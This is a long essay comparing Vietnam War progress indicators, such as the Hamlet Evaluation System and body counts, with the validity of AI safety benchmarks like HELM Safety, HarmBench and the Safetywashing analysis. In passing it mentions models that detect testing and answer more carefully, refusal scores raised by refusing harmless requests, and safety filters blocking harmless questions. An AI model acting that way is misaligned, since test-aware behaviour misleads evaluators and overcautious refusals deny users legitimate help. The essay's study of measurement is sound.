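The Americans replaced the system's grading method in 1969. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) explains that two studies in 1968 had found that the advisers' subjective ratings did not always match conditions well. In the new version, HES/70, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some as specific as how many households owned a radio. A computer then combined the answers into a grade.

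Separating the answers from the grade was an improvement. Two advisers who reported the same facts would now give a hamlet the same rating, even if one was more optimistic than the other. Inflating a grade also became harder, because an adviser had to change specific answers that someone else could check.

But the answers still came from the same advisers, who still relied heavily on Vietnamese officials. In the 1968 study, three-quarters of advisers had named the district chief as a source. If the chief wrongly said that the Vietcong no longer came at night and the adviser believed him, the computer would calculate a rating from the wrong answer. A few designers, rather than hundreds of advisers, now decided how much each answer should count, so any mistake they made would be repeated across the ratings. The Vietnam Special Studies Group used only ten of the answers when it made its own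 security ratings from later HES data.

The monthly figures were also less current than they looked, because advisers answered some of the questions only once a quarter. The database repeated those answers in the months between, according to the National Archives' *List of Scanned Documentation*, a guide to the surviving files.

### High ratings and the fall of the South

Late in 1967, the HES rated about two-thirds of South Vietnam's population as relatively secure. The figure fell to around 60 percent after the Tet offensive, but had passed its old level by the end of 1968. It was above 90 percent in the early 1970s, though it dropped temporarily when North Vietnam invaded in the spring of 1972. The grading method changed in 1969, so these figures do not form one continuous series. The drop after Tet suggests that advisers would report bad news when it was plain enough, although the earlier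 ratings had given little warning of the offensive.

South Vietnam fell in April 1975 to a conventional invasion by North Vietnamese divisions with tanks and artillery. HES records end in January 1974, so the system could not have predicted this directly. But a reader of the ratings in 1972 might well have thought the country was in good shape.

The HES ratings were arguably roughly right about what they measured. By 1972 the guerrillas were much weaker in the countryside, and the North Vietnamese army, rather than the guerrillas, finished the war. But the ratings were not a valid measure of whether South Vietnam would survive without American help, because American aircraft, money and advisers were helping to protect the hamlets being rated. A high grade also did not mean that villagers would take risks for their government. The Americans ran separate opinion polls to find out what people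 thought.

Even the security items were harder to interpret than they looked. In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, Kalyvas and Kocher (2009) used HES data and found that the Vietcong killed civilians selectively, mainly where they had the upper hand but not full control. American and South Vietnamese forces used indiscriminate violence mostly where the Vietcong were strongest. There was less violence in the most contested areas than in either of these.

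A quiet hamlet was not necessarily safe. It could get an A for military incidents only if none occurred nearby during the month, but a month without incidents could also mean that neither side had enough control to know whom to attack. Advisers and analysts had agreed most closely on this item, but they may have been right about the number of incidents and still wrong about who controlled the hamlet.

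### When the score helped choose bombing targets

Pool and colleagues had suggested that advisers could use the HES to identify priority areas for military operations, while warning that it was not yet reliable enough for planning hamlet by hamlet. After the revision, Air Force planners considered individual hamlet scores, along with enemy movements, the position of friendly troops and other factors, when allocating each week's bombing missions.

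Dell and Querubin used rounding to measure the effect of the scores. The computer calculated a security score between 1 and 5 for each hamlet, but printed only the nearest whole number. A hamlet at 2.4 therefore appeared as a 2 and one at 2.6 as a 3, although conditions in the two might be almost the same. Comparing hamlets just below and just above the rounding cut-offs comes close to an experiment that assigns the worse printed score at random.

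Aircraft were more likely to bomb hamlets just below a cut-off than those just above it. The two groups had looked similar before they got their scores, and their bombing rates did not differ in this way during a trial period in 1969, when the computer calculated scores but nobody distributed them. This is strong evidence that the printed scores themselves influenced where aircraft bombed.

The bombing strengthened the Vietcong and weakened the government. Dell and Querubin estimate that going from no strikes to the average level raised the probability that a village had a Vietcong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, relative to a sample average of 38 percent. The probability of an active Vietcong political organization rose by 25 points. The probability that the government collected taxes fell by 25 points, and access to primary school fell by 16 points.

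Some of these outcomes come from the HES itself, and an adviser who had just seen a village bombed might have rated it more harshly for that reason. But opinion surveys and military records showed similar patterns. Strictly, the estimates apply only to hamlets near the cut-offs, and they are valid only if the rounded score affected those hamlets through bombing alone. Dell and Querubin found no evidence that commanders used the score systematically to allocate ground troops or other resources.

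*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) had also found that bombing increased Vietcong activity. It used earlier Vietcong activity to predict which places the Americans would bomb. Dell and Querubin object that places where the Vietcong were already active would probably have had more trouble later anyway. The rounding avoids this problem, which makes their result more convincing.

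Bombing also lowered a hamlet's security, which reduced its score for the next quarter, and the lower score made more bombing likely. Even an accurate score could sustain this cycle, because the mistake was in how planners responded to a low score.

This case meets two parts of the test for displacement better than Attleboro or Ewell's promotion does. It involves particular decisions, and the rounding shows that the indicator influenced them. It is less clear that the planners had evidence at the time that the bombing was defeating its purpose. They could see scores fall after a strike, but could reasonably suppose that the Vietcong had already been gaining ground there. Telling the two explanations apart would have required comparing similar hamlets on either side of a cut-off, as Dell and Querubin did more than forty years later.

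## Why organizations came to be guided by their indicators

Many American officials distrusted the war's indicators but used them anyway. Proposed explanations include Washington's demand for good news, the Army's short tours and the Pentagon's enthusiasm for systems analysis. Daddis puts more weight on the headquarters' failure to decide what it was trying to achieve. These could all be true, but they lead to different predictions. If officials mainly wanted good news, bad news should be missing from the reports, whereas if enthusiasm for systems analysis was to blame, the analysts should have been the people most easily misled by the indicators.

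### Washington's demand for progress

By the end of 1966, the press, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the embassy in Saigon, McNamara and Johnson all wanted evidence of progress in the Vietnam War. American casualties were rising, and the war's cost was threatening Johnson's domestic programs. In late 1967 the White House ran a media campaign to shore up public support.

Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, needed progress for another reason. He was bringing American troops home under a policy called Vietnamization, which left the fighting to South Vietnam's own forces. Each withdrawal was easier to defend if those forces seemed to be improving. In February 1971 they invaded Laos with American air support but no American ground troops, and they pulled out well ahead of schedule. MACV reported more than 14,000 enemy killed, and Nixon said the campaign had assured the next round of withdrawals.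 Abrams and Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were privately worried about how the South Vietnamese had performed. But Nixon had strong political reasons to keep withdrawing troops regardless, so the count may have been only an excuse.

Larsen argues in *Substitute for Victory* that politicians used performance measurements to show progress to the media and the public, while military commands used them partly to evade political interference. Visiting officials find it hard to overrule a headquarters that can answer every question with a chart.

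MACV's omissions give this explanation some support. Daddis finds that from early 1966 MACV repeatedly played down the hamlets destroyed, civilians killed and refugees created in its operations. But plenty of bad news did reach Washington. In August 1966, after nearly a year of American search-and-destroy operations, MACV estimated enemy strength at 282,000, up 52,000 from January. At about the same time, a conference between McNamara and the admiral in charge of Pacific Command showed that MACV had achieved none of the six goals set at Honolulu. A headquarters that cared only about pleasing its superiors would have hidden both facts. By September 1967 MACV was holding its estimate of enemy strength below 300,000, so the pressure may have grown as the war became less popular.

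The demand for progress explains which figures officials publicized better than it explains why MACV collected so many others.

### Short tours and careers

Most officers spent about a year in Vietnam. Robert Thompson, a British expert on counterinsurgency, thought these short tours made commanders and staff depend on statistics. This is plausible, since a newly arrived officer couldn't tell whether a village was friendlier than it had been two years earlier, but could read a chart of the trend.

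John Paul Vann, a former Army adviser who had joined the American aid agency, said at a symposium in 1966 that Americans on one- or two-year tours looked for factors that would reflect their own contributions. He considered many of these factors almost meaningless, because the attitudes that mattered in Vietnam had formed over decades.

Short tours also made the reporting system harder to fix. A RAND analyst compared the Army's memory to a recording tape "erased every twelve months". Staff officers waiting for a command of their own had little reason to spend the year arguing that the monthly report was useless.

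Officers had a career incentive to shade their reports. In 1963 an American embassy official visited an outpost in the Mekong Delta, where the senior officer said things were going exceptionally well. After that officer left the room, his deputy said the situation was deteriorating rapidly. The official found the deputy more persuasive, but a written report would probably have included only the senior officer's view.

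The generals who later said body counts were inflated support this explanation, but the hamlet advisers who said they felt little career pressure are evidence against it. Superiors judged combat officers by kills, but in 1967 few judged advisers by hamlet grades, which may explain the difference. So career pressure probably distorted a measure mainly once it had become a target. It doesn't explain the volume of reporting, because an ambitious officer would be better off reporting only a few flattering figures.

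### Systems analysis

McNamara brought civilian analysts into the Pentagon to compare military choices by their costs and measurable results, an approach known as systems analysis. Daddis thinks that the Army already liked to treat problems as engineering, and that the analysts' requests for data pushed it towards a mechanical system of reporting. One Defense Department paper concluded that the American mission had become "mesmerized by statistics of known doubtful validity" and believed only those that showed progress.

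The analysts were less easily misled. From the war's own statistics, McNamara's Office of Systems Analysis found that the enemy lost large numbers of men only when it chose to stand and fight, and so could keep its losses sustainable. This was one of the best arguments against attrition that anyone in the government made.

Others in the government also openly disputed the office's figures. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War*, a collection of the analysts' articles, includes two pieces from 1967 titled "RVNAF Effectiveness: A Rebuttal" (referring to the Republic of Vietnam Armed Forces) and a set of Army comments from 1968.

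Systems analysis gave numbers prestige and helped create demand for them, but MACV lacked the analysis itself. Its former intelligence chief recalled that "information poured in" but that little use was made of it.

### Collecting everything and ranking nothing

According to History News Network's *Judging What's Vital*, in which Daddis summarizes his thesis, the Hamlet Evaluation System alone produced an average of 90,000 pages of reports a month. The Army in Vietnam as a whole produced 14,000 pounds of reports a day.

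Daddis borrows the idea of a "dominant indicator", the measure an organization treats as central when it judges its own performance, from the political scientist Scott Gartner. In the usual account of Vietnam, the dominant indicator was the body count. Daddis argues that MACV never had one, because few of its officers knew how to judge progress against an insurgency and because it never agreed on whether the main threat was North Vietnam's regular army or the Vietcong's political organization in the villages. American units therefore set out to destroy enemy forces, clear areas and protect people, and a good measure of one task could be a poor measure of another. A RAND analyst wrote late in the war that nobody could measure progress toward victory because nobody had clearly defined it.

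MACV's "Measurement of Progress" briefings support this thesis. At the commanders' conference on 20 November 1966, the briefing covered enemy personnel, enemy incidents and the security of the population. Commanders also got figures such as 40,660 rounds of naval gunfire and 167 million leaflets dropped, about ten for every person in South Vietnam. These figures measured American effort, but not whether anyone had read a leaflet or changed sides because of one. Daddis finds that no one linked the statistics to MACV's larger goals. A June 1972 briefing was still much the same kind of list.

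He also accuses MACV of confusing effectiveness with progress, a distinction that HistoryNet's *Measuring the Metrics Problem in Vietnam* highlights in its review of his later book. Effectiveness is how good a battalion is at killing enemy soldiers, while progress is whether the South Vietnamese government gains ground as a result. Most of MACV's combat statistics measured effectiveness, but commanders often took them as evidence of progress.

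MACV's ratings of South Vietnam's forces had a similar problem. They came from the System for Evaluating the Effectiveness of RVNAF (SEER), which combined operating statistics with questionnaires that American advisers answered each quarter. MACV's *A System for Evaluating the Effectiveness of RVNAF* (1970) covers the first quarter of that year in 69 charts. Its summary reports that the army's combat battalions had reached a record kill ratio of 5.4 to 1 and were putting 61 percent of their effort into combat operations, the highest share in two years.

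The next pages of the summary are much less encouraging. Junior officers and sergeants were still weak leaders, intelligence often arrived too late to use, and 12 percent of battalion advisers said their units were not aggressive in contact with the enemy. The desertion rate in major combat units was 30 per 1,000 men.

Someone in Washington would have wanted to know whether this army could soon fight without American help. The kill ratio suggested that it could, despite the desertions, which suggested otherwise, but the summary listed the two under separate headings and did not weigh them against each other. Trends were also hard to follow because MACV had rewritten the questionnaire in late 1969, and it acknowledged that some trend lines had a break at that point.

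MACV had some better evidence. At the 1966 symposium, Major Robert Osborn, who had served in Quang Ngai province, said he counted it a success when a villager warned American troops about mines on the road, and a failure when the villager kept quiet. Such a warning is a useful sign because giving it is risky. MACV collected data on the information villagers volunteered, but this was one of hundreds of indicators and nobody gave it special weight. A commentary in War on the Rocks likewise concludes that nobody could make sense of all the data without a more definite strategy for ranking it.

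Daddis sometimes overstates his case, as when he writes that MACV had "measured everything and, in a real sense, measured nothing". The Honolulu goals were explicit. In December 1966 MACV rated 59.6 percent of the population as secure, against a goal of 60 percent, though its own staff had doubts about the hamlet and census figures. Westmoreland had also ranked attrition above pacification. But MACV had no way to decide what to do when its goals conflicted. Heavy firepower raised the body count but also drove people from their homes, and commanders could not learn from any report how many refugees were too many.

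With that correction, I think the thesis explains headquarters better than the other accounts do, while careers and short tours better explain the behavior of combat units. The two are probably connected, because when a headquarters doesn't say which of a hundred measures matters most, an officer in the field will watch the one his superior asks about.

This is a different failure from fixation on one number, and it calls for the opposite remedy. A commander who looks only at enemy dead needs other evidence, but a headquarters with 14,000 pounds of reports a day needs to decide which evidence would change its plans. Another indicator would only add to the reports. Having so many reports also makes it easy to find support for a decision already made. In 1970, an optimist could accurately cite MACV's kill ratio, and a pessimist could accurately cite its desertion figures.

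### Information and incentives

*Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) uses a principal-agent model, which economists apply when one party depends on another whose work it can't fully see. In Vietnam, the principal could be the US military command (MACV) and the agents its combat units. The principal cannot observe its objective, so it looks at a metric instead. Some agents share the principal's aims, while others just maximize the metric.

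The principal might use the metric to learn how the war is going or to give the agents an incentive to behave well. A metric can be good for one purpose and bad for the other.

Suppose a metric M(a, c) and a goal G(a, c) both depend on a unit's actions, a, and on circumstances it doesn't control, c, such as the terrain and the enemy's plans. The metric is useful as information if G is usually high when M is high. As an incentive, it helps if G rises when the unit changes a to raise M, and does harm if G falls.

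Osborn's mine warnings might be a good source of information, because villagers who trust the government are more likely to give them. But they could be a terrible incentive, because a unit that needs ten warnings a month can pay informers or threaten people until it gets them. The number of nights that soldiers spend guarding a village has the opposite problem. Rewarding it might improve protection, but it is a poor measure of whether the village is safe, since the most dangerous villages may need the most guarding.

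The model also explains how a principal can become too optimistic without anyone falsifying a report. Suppose headquarters believes that all its units share its aims, and so assumes that each does a sensible mix of work. A unit that maximizes the metric would score high even in poor conditions, by dropping the work that doesn't count. Headquarters would then wrongly take the high score as a sign that the war is going well.

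A headquarters that discounts every high score will be fooled less often, but it will also undervalue the units that earned their scores honestly.

The model assumes that the principal knows what it wants, even if it cannot see it. That assumption fits a division commander's dealings with the battalions better than it fits MACV headquarters as Daddis describes it.

### How effort moves to what counts

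The management scholar Steven Kerr observes in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995, updated from a 1975 article) that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting almost everything else. He gives the example of American soldiers, who generally went home from the Second World War when it was won. In Vietnam, they went home when their tours ended, regardless of how the war was going. The Army hoped they would fight to win, but the tour system rewarded them for staying alive until they could go home.

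Kerr partly blames managers' fascination with objective measures and with behavior that is easy to see. Kerr also suggests that some people who set rewards are getting what they want, whatever they say they hope for. If Larsen is right that politicians mainly wanted to show progress, then some of the reporting in Vietnam gave them what they wanted.

A small example shows how much damage a shift in effort can do. Suppose a unit has 10 units of effort to divide between fighting and village security, and that

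metric = 2 × fighting

goal = fighting + 3 × village security

| Use of effort | Fighting | Village security | Metric | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| All fighting | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| All village security | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

If headquarters rewards the metric, a unit that had split its effort evenly between fighting and village security switches entirely to fighting. The metric rises from 10 to 20, while the goal falls from 20 to 10. If headquarters had learned from evenly split units that the goal was always twice the metric, it would now estimate the goal at 40. A unit that spends all its effort on village security does the most good but gets the worst possible score.

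Checking whether the metric correlates with the goal would not reveal the problem. Take three units with 6, 10 and 14 units of effort.

| Effort available | Even split: metric | Even split: goal | All fighting: metric | All fighting: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 14 | 14 | 28 | 28 | 14 |

The goal is always twice the metric with an even split and half the metric with all fighting. In both cases the correlation across units is 1, because larger units do more of everything. An analyst who checked the correlation before and after the reward would conclude that nothing had gone wrong, although the three units' combined achievement had fallen from 60 to 30. The correlation would fall only if the analyst mixed units that had switched with units that hadn't. It is about −0.07 across all six pairs of metric and goal in the table, which count each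 unit once under each regime. Without such a mix, the analyst would need some direct measure of how much the goal had changed to detect the problem.

This example is simpler than real units are. The first patrol in a village probably does more good than the twentieth, so putting all the effort into security would rarely be best. The example also ignores that rewards can make people work harder. But a unit of 10 that spent all its effort on fighting would have to double that effort just to get the goal back to 20.

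Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when it makes sense to reward a measured task if another important task cannot be measured. They assume that people will do some useful work without being paid by results. If the measured and unmeasured tasks compete for the same effort, a stronger reward for one draws effort away from the other. Leaving aside the cost of exposing workers to the luck in their scores, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

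B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ is the value of a little more measured effort, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured effort, and d is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each unit of measured effort gained.

In the example, B₁ is 1 for fighting and B₂ is 3 for village security. Each unit of effort spent on fighting takes one unit from security, so d is 1 and the best reward for fighting is 1 − 3 = −2. Headquarters should not reward fighting at all. If each unit of fighting took only a fifth of a unit from security, d would be 0.2, the best reward would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and a modest bonus would help. Rewarding fighting helps only when d is below a third.

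This is why Holmstrom and Milgrom think a fixed salary can be better than pay for results, even when someone can measure part of the job accurately. Measuring the fighting better would not solve the problem either, because nobody would be measuring village security. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people. MACV partly did this by leaving most pacification to South Vietnamese forces, but an American battalion could still undo that work by shelling a village.

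### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal can diverge when people select by the proxy or try to change it. None of the four quite describes a headquarters that collects hundreds of indicators and acts on no particular one. They better describe how the combat units behaved and how officials used particular figures.

The regressional variant comes from selection and doesn't require anyone to cheat or even change their behavior. Picking the highest scorers also selects for whatever makes scores differ from the goal, including luck. Suppose ten battalion commanders are equally good, and one happens to run into an enemy regiment. That commander will have the highest body count and may get the promotion. Luck affects the record more when commands are short, because six months may include only a few large battles.

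In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails when the proxy reaches extreme values. Killing some of the enemy's regular troops could make nearby villages safer, but the firepower that produced very high body counts also destroyed the countryside, which Daddis notes helped the Vietcong to recruit. Similarly, when units in the worked example shift entirely to fighting, headquarters is relying on a relationship it learned from units that divided their effort.

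The causal variant happens when people raise a proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. The kill ratio in the SEER reports is an example. A better army usually has a better kill ratio, but American bombers could also raise the South Vietnamese army's ratio without making the army any better. The ratio therefore partly measured American help that was about to end. When the South Vietnamese went into Laos in 1971, a year after their record quarter, their officers struggled to plan operations and coordinate fire support and supplies without the usual American oversight.

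In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims acts on the proxy. Examples include Blanken and Lepore's metric-maximizing agent and an officer who pads the body count to get promoted. A longer record would help separate a good commander from a lucky one, but it would not expose an officer who padded the figures every month.

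## What AI safety benchmarks measure

An AI safety benchmark reduces hundreds of model answers to one percentage, much as the Hamlet Evaluation System reduced 18 grades to one letter. The percentage can rise because the model is safer, because the judge is more lenient, or because the model is more capable in general.

### From a harmful request to a safety average

HELM Safety, a leaderboard that Stanford University researchers launched in 2024, gives each language model a single score, averaged over five datasets. One of these is HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful material, such as help with a cyberattack. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., October 2026) audits how HELM Safety turns HarmBench answers into a score.

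Someone chose these 400 requests from everything people might ask, and the selection doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate in a category by that category's share of real queries. On one benchmark, Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful or toxic ones. In a collection of real conversations, those topics made up 0.05 and 0.14 percent of queries.

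self-harm: (1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 ≈ 0.000011

hate: (1 − 0.951) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.000069

The estimated exposure is about 11 harmful answers per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate, a sixfold difference, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points. The estimate assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's. This is doubtful, partly because a model that detects that it is being tested may answer more carefully.

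Next, two other language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade each answer on a five-point scale, and HELM Safety averages their grades into a score between 0 and 1. If the five points are evenly spaced, an answer graded 5 by one judge and 3 by the other scores 0.75, the same as an answer graded 4 by both. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't show whether the judges agreed on how safe the answer was.

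HELM Safety averages the scores for all the requests, which treats them as equally serious. Of the 398 requests in the audit, 100 asked for copyrighted text and 56 concerned chemical or biological harm.

| Requests handled safely | Copyright (100) | Chemical or biological (56) | All others (242) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 56 | 242 | 75% |
| Model B | 100 | 0 | 198 | 75% |

A model that will reproduce a copyrighted book but refuses everything else gets the same score as a model that helps with every chemical and biological request.

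The last step averages HarmBench with the other four datasets. Three of those also contain harmful requests, and nearly every model now refuses almost all of them. The audit's strict standard requires full marks from both judges. Models meet it on 92 to 94 percent of the items in those three datasets and 67 percent of the items in HarmBench. Since HarmBench is one dataset of five, a model that drops 20 points on it drops only 4 points in the headline average.

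### How much depends on the judge

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (November 2026), Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much the grading step matters. They collected answers from 13 open models to five benchmarks of harmful requests, all with categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies. They then graded every answer with all five benchmarks' scoring methods, each consisting of a judge model, its instructions, and its threshold for calling an answer unsafe.

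These are the results for the answers to one benchmark's prompts, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scoring method | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The answers were the same in every row. The ForbiddenQuestions method flags almost anything that looks like an answer, while the JailbreakBench method flags only specific harmful details. Either standard could be right for some purpose, but a reader who sees only "12 percent unsafe" will form a very different impression of the same models than one who sees only "97 percent unsafe."

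Changing the scoring method shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 compared with 0.099). This held for only eight of the 13 models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

A harsh judge would matter little if every method still ranked the models in the same order. The methods mostly agreed on which models were the safest and least safe. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models that had been deliberately altered to remove their ability to refuse were always among the four least safe. But one model adapted for finance moved across nine places in the ranking, depending on the combination of prompts and scoring.

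Agreement also varied by topic. The average correlation between benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy, so a company that wanted to call its model the best at protecting privacy would have a fair chance of finding a benchmark that ranked it first.

### Whether refusal is one quality

Even with a fixed judge, a HarmBench percentage is easy to interpret only if it reflects a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues tested whether it does, using results from 81 models. If so, a single number for each model, combined with facts about each request such as its difficulty, should predict which requests the model handles safely.

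Three numbers per model predicted a hidden fifth of the results better than one number did. The three numbers separately covered direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text, and copyright. The prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) was 0.258 with three numbers and 0.322 for the best version with one. The error was also lower with three numbers in each of five repeats with different random splits.

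The copyright items seem to be the main problem. A model's ability to recite a book depends mostly on whether it memorized the book in training, which has little to do with recognizing a dangerous request. When the researchers removed these items, separate numbers for direct and embedded requests still predicted better than one number, but the gap was smaller (0.278 against 0.293). The two tendencies correlated at 0.785. A HarmBench score without the copyright items would probably be a tolerable summary of refusal, at least for these models.

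The mixture also complicates comparisons between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability still performed differently on 13 requests, but only one difference remained when the researchers matched the models separately on each kind of request. This suggests that some apparent gaps between companies come from the mix of requests, though with only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, the test could easily have missed real differences.

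### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether a model's safety scores would rise simply because the model had become more capable. They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability tests, on subjects from school mathematics to medicine. They rescaled each test so that the average model scored 0 and every test had the same spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the tests that separated the models most:

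capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results, because models that do well on one capability test usually do well on the others.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. A negative correlation therefore means the more capable models tended to score worse on that safety benchmark.

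| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Overseeing AI work on long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get around refusals | −31% |
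| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −88% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues report that the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. This comparison makes the safety benchmarks look a little worse than they should, because they were correlated with a composite of 12 tests, which is less noisy than any single test. If the composite explains 71 percent of the variation, a typical capability test should correlate with it at about √0.71, or 84 percent. ETHICS and TruthfulQA came very close to that, so among these models they behaved much like two more capability tests.

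About half of the safety benchmarks examined in "Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" correlated closely with general capability. This allows capability gains to be presented as safety progress, which the paper calls safetywashing. For example, a company can train a larger model, accurately report a higher TruthfulQA score and announce that the model is safer. Safetywashing doesn't have to be deliberate, and the paper also attributes it to grant applications and the habit of treating anything a safety team publishes as safety research.

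The Brier score is a common measure of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but its formula also rewards accuracy itself. The score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. A model that always gives 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that always gives 100 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.10. Among the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5 percent, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 20.1 percent.

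Some safety does come with capability. A model that knows more medicine should make fewer dangerous mistakes about drug doses, and it makes no difference to the patient whether the improvement came from safety research or from a bigger model.

Ren and colleagues largely accept this, but argue that if a safety property improves with scale anyway, safety researchers should spend their time on problems that scale won't fix. They add that overall risk need not fall, because the more capable models also knew more that could help someone build a weapon. The second point is a good reply to the claim that a rising TruthfulQA score proves a model is safer, but it doesn't disprove the gain in truthfulness.

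The correlations may also arise because the developers who can afford to train the most capable models do the most safety training. A comparison across 26 models can't separate the effects of capability from those of safety training. Changing only the safety training of one model and testing it again would be more informative.

### Benchmarks that share a name

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether tests measure what their names suggest. Two tests of the same quality should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues adapted this idea in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), running 53 models on 56 AI benchmarks, 39 of them about safety.

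Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in similar orders, but safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly. Some pairs of refusal benchmarks, and some pairs of bias benchmarks, had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are bad, since "bias" covers many different things and a model could do well on one and poorly on another. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim of reduced bias unless they know which test was used.

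The clearest example is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one question of this type, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct reply is that the passage doesn't contain the answer. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. The models' accuracy on BBQ had a correlation with their results on reasoning benchmarks that was 0.15 higher than its correlation with their results on other bias benchmarks.

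In the same test, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer who tracks only the refusal score can raise it by making the model less likely to answer anything that sounds sensitive.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. About 78 percent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent gave evidence for construct validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

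Only 8 percent of those benchmarks concerned alignment, so the review is mainly about capability testing. Its measurements were also fairly rough. When two experts coded the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

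### Saturation and the worst case

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, and so near the highest score anyone has reached, that it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure this by comparing the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation = e^(−R²)

SE is the difference that chance alone might produce. If the gap is small compared with SE, the result is close to 1. The study rated 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning a result of 0.7 or more.

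The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to keep very large tests from dominating. For example, if the best model scores 95 percent on a 400-question test and the fifth scores 93 percent, their method treats the test as having 20 questions and gives a saturation of 0.93, which they class as very high. Using all 400 questions would give 0.24, which they class as low. The order of the benchmarks hardly changes between the two methods, so the study is better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

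If a test is valid and every leading model passes it, the models may have learned the task. The three nearly saturated refusal datasets in HELM Safety, for example, could mean that today's models reliably refuse plainly worded harmful requests. A saturated test can still identify a weak model, because a new model that scored 70 percent would stand out, but it can't show which of two high-scoring models is safer.

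A high average score can also hide failures that matter more for safety than in a quiz. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 groups of four closely related questions, and each model tried every question six times. The researchers used those results to estimate how often a model would answer correctly on all 16 tries at a group, four per question.

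| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so these failure rates will be higher than on everyday tasks. The exam doesn't test safety, although safety filters blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on 1.6 percent of its attempts at these harmless questions.

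The pattern of failures matters for refusal scores. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's tries had an independent 97.8 percent chance of success, it would get all 16 right about 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its failures clustered on a few questions. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions a model always got wrong and the rest to questions it sometimes got wrong.

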